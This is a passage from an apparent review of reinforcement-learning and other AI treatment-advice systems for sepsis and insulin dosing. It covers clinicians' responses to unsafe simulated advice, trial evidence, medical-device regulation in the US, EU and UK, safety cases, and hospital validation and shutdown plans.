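| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiated, taking some parts and leaving others | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Took all of it or none | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always accepted at least part | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

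Negotiation was the most common pattern, but the advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions. When clinicians negotiated, they often changed the order of treatment. One agreed that a patient might need norepinephrine but would give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Retrospective estimates do not cover such compromises because they score the policy's own combination of fluid and vasopressor. A doctor who accepts only half of that combination may give a treatment that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone.

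Clinicians had practical reasons for hesitating to follow the AI Clinician's recommendations. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI Clinician had no access to such tests. Its dose levels also looked strange to people who order fluid by the half-litre. One clinician compared a recommendation of 75 mL over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That figure came from the way the developers had divided recorded doses into five levels, which simplified the calculation but made the system less credible to clinicians.

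### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice from an AI. One at a time, 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the doctor first prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

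The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI system. They gave each doctor six, and made two of them unsafe by suggesting extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
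| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion afterwards | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (mL/hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors distinguished well between safe and unsafe advice, but would have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead. Festor and colleagues also give a higher figure of 92% for unsafe advice caught, which includes cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. This count is generous because doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request for help does not prove that they had noticed the danger. A senior colleague may also be unavailable at night.

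The unsafe advice also moved vasopressor doses more than the safe advice did, probably because it was so far from what doctors had planned. A doctor who rejects an extreme dose may still adjust their own dose towards it. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for help, which provides some protection.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead. The experiment shows that a colleague can weaken a doctor's resistance to bad advice, but a single scripted nurse does not represent a real team well, since other team members might just as easily spot an error the doctor had missed.

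Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. In an earlier experiment cited by Nagendran and colleagues, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The intensive-care doctors did much better, but they were judging extreme errors in their own specialty. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 79% of 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at an American hospital group agreed that over-reliance on AI could harm patients. Fewer of them would trust its recommendations for a critically ill patient (44%) than for a stable one (75%).

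Rejecting too many recommendations is also a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop them at the rates in the simulation. They would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations, but also about 276 of the 950 safe ones. About seven of every eight recommendations they stopped would have been safe. Doctors who find that most of their objections were unnecessary might object less often, but the simulation was too short to show whether this happens.

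Explanations are meant to help doctors see why a recommendation is wrong. To see whether doctors used them this way, the same team recorded the eye movements of 19 of the 38 doctors (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Four explanations appeared next to each recommendation: how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the most influential measurements, and similar past patients.

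Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be reliable with so few doctors. Doctors also did not return to the chart or the monitor more often after seeing unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose without working out where the system had gone wrong.

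This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. Every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how many unsafe doses doctors would have stopped without them. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, which gave doctors little reason to study them.

### When a reviewer rejects the unfamiliar

Researchers build learned policies hoping to find treatments that work better than current practice. Both these treatments and the policy's mistakes will sometimes look wrong to a doctor trained in current practice. A reviewer who rejects every unfamiliar dose protects patients from the mistakes but also blocks any improvement. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

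The value of a review depends on whether the reviewer can tell the two apart. Let $q$ be the share of unfamiliar recommendations that are better than usual care, $b$ the average benefit of following one of these, and $h$ the average harm of following one of the others. If the reviewer accepts good ones with probability $a_g$ and bad ones with probability $a_b$, the average gain per recommendation is

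$$q\,a_g\,b - (1-q)\,a_b\,h$$

When the reviewer cannot tell them apart, both probabilities equal some number $a$, and the gain becomes $a\,[\,qb-(1-q)h\,]$. The review then shrinks the policy's effect but does not change whether the policy helps or harms.

Suppose a policy makes one unfamiliar recommendation for each of 100 patients. Following the recommendation would lower the risk of death by 2 percentage points for 60 of them and raise it by 2 points for the other 40. The table shows the expected number of lives saved.

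| Reviewer | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Lives saved per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Rejects most unfamiliar doses | 17% | 17% | 0.07 |
| Tells good from bad fairly well | 71% | 17% | 0.72 |

The last row uses the acceptance rates from the simulated ward, but there is little reason to expect the same rates here. Unsafe advice in that experiment was advice that most doctors would consider inappropriate, so the doctors showed only that they could recognise a large departure from normal practice. None of the recommendations looked wrong but would have helped, so the experiment could not test whether doctors would recognise one that did.

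This problem would arise often with the AI Clinician, because in nearly a third of its states clinicians had rarely chosen the action it recommends. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one clinician objected to its advice to start a vasopressor, saying "We never jump straight to vasopressors". CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS do not show whether she was right, because their patients had already received at least a litre of fluid. She had to judge the advice by her training, the standard the policy is supposed to improve on.

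Doctors and nurses interviewed at three London hospitals for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) preferred suggestions from the AI Clinician that matched their own views. The group was small, but the interviews suggest that this preference is common. One junior doctor would follow the system on a night shift only if its suggestion seemed sensible and agreed with the doctor's own judgment. Used this way, the system might reassure staff but would rarely change what they do.

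A larger experiment gives a more hopeful picture of how doctors handle imperfect advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical-care physicians on difficult cases from MIMIC-IV. Their system finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. This method, which is not reinforcement learning, is vulnerable to confounding and to chance results in small groups.

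The system had done better than clinicians across 6,928 patients when evaluated by weighted importance sampling, but its advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, including those where very different treatments seemed plausible. The researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment. A panel of five experienced intensive-care physicians had rated every possible treatment in each case without seeing the system's advice, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating.

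| Advice shown | Optimal choices made | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation. They also did somewhat better than doctors without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). When the advice was poor, they often chose a better plan close to it, such as one with the same fluid but a different vasopressor decision. A few wrote that disagreeing with the system made them think harder about the patient.

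Doctors showed some automation bias. They chose the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions when they could see it and 8.0% when they could not. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Showing several options was meant to encourage independent thinking, but it had no detectable benefit, and some doctors found it confusing.

Five experts set the standard, so the experiment could not detect advice better than the panel's own. A recommendation that would save lives would count as an error if the panel disliked it, and a doctor who changed it to one the panel preferred might be making it worse. The panel also rated how likely each treatment was to help or harm the patient without knowing how that patient would weigh survival against disability.

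Other ways of using clinicians as judges have the same limit. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of software that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. If judges cannot tell a machine's treatment plans from a doctor's, the plans are probably not absurd, which is useful to know before a trial. But a policy that visibly improved on doctors' plans would fail such a test.

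With evidence about patients' outcomes, doctors would no longer have to judge each unfamiliar dose by instinct. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a recent review, recommends randomised comparisons for any treatment advice from AI. Some clinicians in the think-aloud study said that a good trial in a leading journal would persuade them. But doctors in the trial would have to follow the advice before that evidence existed. If they followed only half of it, the trial would need about four times as many patients. Researchers could ask doctors to follow the advice unless they can name a specific danger, and record each reason for refusing. This would let doctors reject obvious errors, but not advice that is merely unfamiliar.

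### The AI Clinician in British hospitals

The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London planned to introduce it into patient care in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summarises the first study, which received ethical approval in January 2022. The system would first run in two NHS trusts, the organisations that manage public hospitals in England, without showing clinicians its recommendations, so that researchers could compare them with the treatment patients received. Researchers would later show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether they considered the system acceptable and whether the technology worked.

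*AI Clinician XP2*, the second study's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the first study in more detail. Researchers showed batches of patients' data, with identifying details replaced by codes, to intensive-care doctors who were off duty, so the software's advice could not affect anyone's care. The researchers wanted to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety in current British patients, who might differ from the Boston patients it had learned from.

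The registry listing *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives an estimated enrolment of 15 patients. That may be enough to find a broken data connection or a drug recorded in the wrong units, but it is too few to establish safety. Even if none of the 15 received a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18% of patients.

In XP2, the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London's. The registration lists a planned total of 64 participants, including both senior intensive-care doctors and patients in the first day of sepsis. XP2 is meant to test feasibility before a large randomised trial, so it would not show whether the advice improves survival.

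XP2 excludes patients who are not expected to survive a day and those whose team has limited treatment, for example by ruling out vasopressors. This avoids the confusion with comfort care in the old records, but leaves out many of the people whose wishes would conflict most with a policy that maximises survival. Doctors evaluate the system in the study, but patients only contribute their data.

Neither study appears to have published results. The registry still lists XP1 as enrolling. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, but its entry has not changed since that February, and one copy of the registry gives its status as unknown. Eight years after the AI Clinician was first published, there seems to be no published evidence on how often its live recommendations are sensible, how doctors on duty respond to them, or whether patients do better.

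### Trials in which software guided care

Few AI or other decision-support systems have been tested in randomised trials in intensive care. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho searched five databases up to November 2025 and found ten such trials in adults, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five of the trials tested AI, and the rest tested other decision-support software.

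Eight of the ten trials improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how soon staff noticed that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported lower mortality. One tested a system that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system, so both could help by alerting staff to a patient sooner. This differs from choosing a dose, because staff who receive a warning still decide on the treatment themselves. Munoz and colleagues also found that trial reports often omitted the software version and how staff interacted with it, which makes it hard to tell why a system succeeded or failed.

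A trial can improve the care process without improving survival. Clinical Trials Arena reports a randomised trial, covering 301 patients, in which a language model gave 66 physicians feedback on how well they followed an American checklist for early sepsis treatment. The trial aimed to improve compliance with the checklist. Such feedback will do little for a patient who gains little from closer compliance.

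The best evidence so far for software that sets doses comes from insulin treatment. RL-DITR, a reinforcement-learning system for people with type 2 diabetes, chooses doses using a learned model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the system on 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe low blood sugar.

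All 16 patients received doses guided by the system, so there was no comparison group. People admitted to hospital for uncontrolled diabetes usually improve with regular meals, regular insulin and daily attention from specialists, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the system. The trial does show that a reinforcement-learning system can guide insulin on a ward without obvious harm, at least in a small group.

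In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For five days, an AI system recommended insulin doses for half of the patients, and a doctor reviewed the recommendations on each morning's round. Senior diabetes specialists with more than ten years' experience set the doses for the other half. Patients did not know which group they were in.

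| | AI system | Senior specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time with glucose in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Average glucose (mmol/L) | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The target range was 3.9 to 10 mmol/L, and a sensor on the skin measured glucose throughout the trial. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is about 39 minutes a day, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the system non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more. The system met that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better than the specialists. A system that matches specialists could still be valuable in hospitals that have none.

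Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9%), a far higher rate than in the sepsis experiments. The trial therefore tested the software's doses with almost no changes by doctors. It provides little evidence about whether doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation, since they rarely objected, perhaps because they rarely had reason to.

It is unclear whether this second system uses reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues describe it as AI-based, with "personalized algorithms", and refer to an earlier publication for how it works. Ying also worked on RL-DITR, so the two systems may be related, but that is not enough to count the trial as evidence for reinforcement learning. The trial is still good evidence that software can set insulin doses safely under a doctor's supervision.

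### Why insulin is easier to test than sepsis treatment

Doctors can soon see how insulin affects glucose, the outcome they are trying to control. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, staff measured glucose before each meal and at bedtime, so they could see from the next readings if a dose was too high. The system updated its doses every day. A vasopressor also changes blood pressure within minutes, but better blood pressure does not guarantee survival. Doctors may not know whether a sepsis policy made the right choice until weeks later, after dozens of other decisions.

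Frequent measurement also makes trials smaller. To rule out a loss of $\delta$ with 80% power when the two treatments are equally good, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome between patients. For time in range, the team expected a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and accepted a loss of up to 6 points, which gives 63 patients per group. They planned for 142 patients in total to allow for dropouts.

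Death is a single yes-or-no result for each patient, so it carries much less information. If 30% of patients die, the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points. A loss of 6 points would mean six more deaths per 100 patients, which no hospital would accept. With a limit of two more deaths per 100, the same formula gives about 8,200 patients per group, 130 times as many as in the insulin trial.

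The diabetes patients were also well enough to give written consent. Few people in septic shock can, and relatives may not know whether the patient would have agreed. Sepsis researchers can sometimes build a trial into ordinary care, as VASSPR did, but a policy that changes doses every few hours is harder to introduce that way than a single threshold for starting a drug.

These advantages do not carry over to all insulin treatment. Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and their system set doses of injected insulin one day at a time. Patients in intensive care often have several of these conditions and receive insulin by continuous infusion, so a policy learned from the Insulin4RL records would need its own trial.

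Finally, the specialists and the software had the same target, and the researchers could compare them by a single number, time in range. Five days in range is only a proxy for what patients want from diabetes treatment, such as avoiding blindness or kidney failure, but few patients would object to it as a short-term goal. Sepsis has no comparable number, because patients differ in how they weigh survival against disability.

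## What regulators and hospitals need before use

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom would probably apply to a rule like OVISS, which recommends when to start vasopressin, so a company would need evidence of safety and performance before selling it to hospitals. Each hospital would then have to check that the rule works with its own patients, staff and computers. Device law mainly covers whether software is safe and does what its maker intends, and gives little guidance on whose idea of a good outcome should shape its recommendations.

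### When treatment advice counts as a medical device

American law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if the software meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it last reissued on 29 January 2026. A rule like OVISS would probably fail all four criteria.

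| Legal criterion | FDA's reading | A rule like OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Repeated readings are a pattern, even hourly ones from the patient's record | Uses hourly blood pressure |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Single test results and diagnoses qualify, but patterns do not | Fails for the same reason |
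| Supports a health professional or gives recommendations | A list of options qualifies, but a specific instruction does not | Tells the doctor to start one drug now |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice independently | Urgent decisions leave too little time for review | Advises on septic shock hour by hour |

In FDA's examples, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, and so is software that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids may not be a device if the doctor can review the basis for the suggestions.

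The 2026 guidance also relaxed FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. OVISS would not qualify because it fails the other criteria. There also may not be only one appropriate option, since the VASSPR trial suggests that starting vasopressin early and waiting are both reasonable.

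A developer could offer doctors a set of near-equivalent treatments, as Tang and colleagues did for sepsis doses. That might satisfy the third criterion, but the hourly readings and the time pressure would remain. A policy that produces one recommendation a day, like the one for loop diuretics, gives doctors more time to review the reasons for it. FDA staff said in a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

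The fourth criterion assumes that doctors with enough time and information will judge the advice for themselves. In the experiments with simulated patients, doctors seemed to recognise unsafe doses without using the explanations much, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

### Authorisation, retraining and automatic control

A company can seek FDA authorisation in three main ways. Under the 510(k) route, it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the most evidence.

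In 2024, FDA used the De Novo route to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. A company could not easily claim that a vasopressin rule is equivalent to it, because estimating risk and choosing treatment are different uses. The rule would therefore probably need De Novo authorisation or premarket approval. The evidence FDA expects also depends on what the company claims, and a claim that the rule saves lives would be hard to support without a randomised trial.

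Before authorisation, researchers can test a device on patients under an investigational device exemption. If the device could seriously harm patients, the study needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. This would almost certainly apply to a rule that influences vasopressor treatment.

Retraining may change a model's advice after FDA has authorised it. Since December 2022, American law has let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In its guidance, FDA asks the company to describe the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. Once FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

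For the vasopressin rule, a plan might allow yearly retraining with the same inputs and reward, and require each new version to pass fixed tests. A new reward should not count as a routine update, even if the software and its intended use stay the same, because it changes what the rule is trained to achieve.

Retraining on records collected while the policy is in use can also weaken the evidence. If doctors follow 95% of the recommendations to start vasopressin, only 50 of every 1,000 patients recommended the drug go without it, and doctors probably had a reason to withhold it from many of those 50. The new records would have less overlap than the old ones, meaning fewer similar patients who were treated differently, and perhaps more confounding. Hospitals could preserve better evidence by continuing to randomise patients for whom starting the drug and waiting seem equally good.

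Different guidance applies to software that adjusts an infusion pump on its own. In 2023, the FDA published technical guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and change treatment automatically. It covers faulty sensors, safe fallback modes, tests with simulated patients, and how staff take back control. A system that only advises a doctor is not closed-loop in this sense.

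Closed-loop devices usually steer towards a measurable target, such as a blood pressure of 65 to 75 mm Hg, so engineers can test how well they hold it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician has no such target. It aims to improve survival months later, and no sensor can show within the hour that a dose was wrong. Using it to control doses automatically would therefore require much stronger evidence than using it to give advice.

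### European Union device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with stricter requirements for higher classes. *Software & SaMD classification* explains that the regulation's software rule, Rule 11, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, and in class IIb if they could cause serious deterioration. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* notes that a June 2025 revision of the official guidance left the rule's structure unchanged.

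A badly timed vasopressor can kill, which suggests class III. A manufacturer might argue for class IIb because a doctor makes the final decision. In either class, an independent assessor called a notified body must review the device before the manufacturer can sell it.

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device that needs review by a notified body is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its manufacturer then has duties on data quality, risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, event logs, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. These duties add to the device rules, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that they do not change the device's class.

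Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product laws |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices, a year later than planned |
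| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A system on the market before August 2028 must meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid large updates, which could leave hospitals with an outdated treatment policy. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

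The rules may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

Hospitals that use high-risk AI will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They already have a separate duty to support staff in learning about AI.

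The AI Act comes closer than the other laws to requiring a description of the reward. A high-risk system's technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by writing "hospital survival", without asking any patient whether that is the right goal.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Some software therefore falls into a lower risk class than under Rule 11, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed stricter classes. Great Britain accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so a company with European approval may not need a separate British assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

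Great Britain has had stricter rules since June 2025 on how manufacturers monitor their devices and report serious incidents. A manufacturer must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before a clinical study of an unapproved device, and an ethics committee must approve the study.

England also has two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use health software. Each requires a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. An English hospital that adopted the vasopressin rule would therefore need its own safety case as well as the manufacturer's.

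### A safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) built part of one for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used the AMLAS method, which starts with possible harm to patients, turns each hazard into a requirement for the model, and then alternates between testing and changing the model.

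Experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so the team looked for doses that most of them would consider dangerous. The team used advice from clinicians and published research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians gave these doses in the MIMIC-III records. Central venous pressure, listed in the table, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

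| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Decisions at risk | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
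| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe treatment less often than clinicians did for hazards A, B and D. For hazard C, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the p-values are probably too small.

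Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision met the definition of a hazard, and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

| | Unsafe choices among 984,269 decisions | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 90 |

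The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original policy did. The team concluded that the policy had become safer without losing much performance. It did become safer on these four hazards as the team defined them, but the estimated values are poor evidence that it kept most of its performance. Survival scores 100 and death −100, so a value of 99.5 would mean that almost everyone lived. A value of 0 for clinicians would mean that half of their patients died, but 22.5% died in the original study.

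The penalty is also a value judgement. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so, ignoring discounting, a 30-point penalty counts as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. The retrained policy would accept up to that much extra estimated risk to avoid one "unsafe" dose. This trade-off is defensible only if the model's survival estimates are much less reliable than the clinicians' definitions of danger, which may well be the case.

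A penalty discourages unsafe choices but does not rule them out, and the retrained policy still made 18,929. Software could instead withhold any recommendation that meets a hazard definition and ask the doctor to decide. The doctor would still need to be free to choose the withheld dose, because some patients have unusual needs. Festor and colleagues cite patients with bleeding around the brain, who may need a high blood pressure.

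Such exceptions also weaken the comparison with clinicians. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, so they may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. The policy may look safer partly because the records omit the doctors' reasons.

A complete safety case also needs to cover more than four hazards. Festor and colleagues mention the hazard of giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Habli and colleagues add sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which the AI Clinician might recommend because it ignores the patient's earlier states. A safety case for the vasopressin rule should also cover poor blood flow to the fingers or gut, an out-of-date norepinephrine reading, and a patient who has moved to comfort care.

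The study did not include testing in a working hospital. Habli and colleagues argue that developers cannot settle all safety questions before use, because doctors change how they work once they have the software. They therefore want the safety case to change as evidence from practice comes in. They also want developers and safety engineers to share moral accountability for harm, since a doctor cannot fully control or understand how the software reaches its advice.

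### What the hospital has to check

A regulator judges the product, but many dangerous errors depend on the hospital where it is installed. For example, some hospitals record norepinephrine doses by the weight of the active drug and others by the weight of its salt, which is about twice as heavy. A recorded dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min can therefore mean only 0.10 µg/kg/min of the active drug. In a hospital that records the salt, a rule written for active-drug doses would recommend vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches only half the intended dose.

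In local validation, the hospital searches its past records for such errors. It should check the units and missing data, find out when each result became available, and compare how often the rule recommends vasopressin in these records and in the original study. A large difference may mean that the patients differ or that the data feed is wrong.

Silent evaluation repeats these checks on live data. Doctors who are not treating the patients can review a sample of recommendations, preferably without knowing whether each one came from the rule or from a colleague. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of patients would get a dangerous recommendation, the hospital would need to find none among about 300 patients. The AI Clinician's first British study planned to include only 15.

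A governance committee should decide whether the rule moves to the next stage. It needs intensive-care doctors and nurses, a pharmacist, someone who understands the data systems, and former patients or relatives. The developers can present evidence but should not have a vote. The committee should also approve each new version and be responsible for the list of hazards.

Once doctors can see the advice, the hospital should log every recommendation, the software version, the inputs, and what the doctor did. Doctors who override the advice can choose a reason from a short menu, which could list the five reasons that Singh and colleagues describe, plus refusal by the patient or family. The hospital should also check acceptances, because a very high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is excellent or that doctors have stopped evaluating it.

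Death rates are a slow and insensitive way to detect harm from a treatment rule. Suppose a hospital treats 300 patients with septic shock a year, and about 30% of them die. If it compares the year before it starts using the rule with the year after, the 95% interval for the change in the death rate extends about 7 percentage points either way. An increase of four deaths per 100 patients could easily go unnoticed. Hospitals using the same rule should therefore pool their results, and each should watch for earlier warning signs, such as missing inputs or a sudden rise in recommendations.

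The shutdown plan should name people who can switch the rule off at any hour without asking the manufacturer. It should list the events that require a shutdown, such as a faulty data feed or a serious injury that may be linked to the advice. After a shutdown, doctors would return to their usual protocol and review any patient who recently started vasopressin on the rule's advice. A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one, because the screen looks normal even when its advice is based on six-hour-old data. The software should display the age of its data and withdraw its advice when the data are too old.

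### What researchers should report

Professional guidelines list what researchers should include when they publish each kind of study, but they do not set a standard that the software must meet.

| Guideline | Kind of study | What it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | 27 items, including the source of the data, the patients, missing values, fairness, accuracy and access to code |
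| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in live care | 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, including how users worked with the system, whether they followed it, errors and changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | 14 items added to the usual list for trials, including the software version, the handling of poor-quality data, the skills users need and an analysis of errors |

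TRIPOD+AI is an imperfect fit for learned policies because it covers models that predict an outcome rather than choose a treatment. A policy study should also report the reward, the estimated behaviour policy, the effective sample size and how sensitive the result is to hidden confounding. CONSORT-AI includes details that Munoz and colleagues often found missing from reports of intensive-care trials. Neither guideline has an item specifically about whose preferences determined the reward.

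### Evidence about the objective

A company that submits a vasopressin rule should have to defend its reward as carefully as its estimates of benefit. It should state whose preferences it used, how many people answered, what they knew about the possible outcomes, and how it turned their answers into numbers. It should explain how it handled disagreement and what the rule assumes when a patient's wishes are unknown. The FDA has accepted patient-preference studies as supporting evidence since 2016, but companies submit them voluntarily.

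For vasopressin, the questions should match the actual trade-off. People might compare a small improvement in survival with the risk of losing fingers or toes, or with a lower chance of needing dialysis. A general question about quality of life would not show how much weight people give to each of these outcomes.

The developers should then retrain the rule under every set of weights that a patient panel considers reasonable, and count how many patients would get different advice. Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients under one set and 60% under another. At least 27% of patients would get different advice, and more if some patients are recommended the drug only under the second set. For patients whose advice changes, the rule should leave the choice to the doctor and family, or follow a default the hospital has openly chosen. OVISS would need this test, because its apparent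 benefit depended on its reward weights.

### Stages for one vasopressin rule

The stages below apply these requirements to a vasopressin rule like OVISS. The numerical limits are suggestions, and a committee should set its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Stop if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does the reward reflect what patients value? | Preference study with survivors, relatives and clinicians; retraining under other reasonable weights | Advice changes for more than 10% of patients and the rule cannot defer in those cases | Panel in which patients and relatives have a majority |
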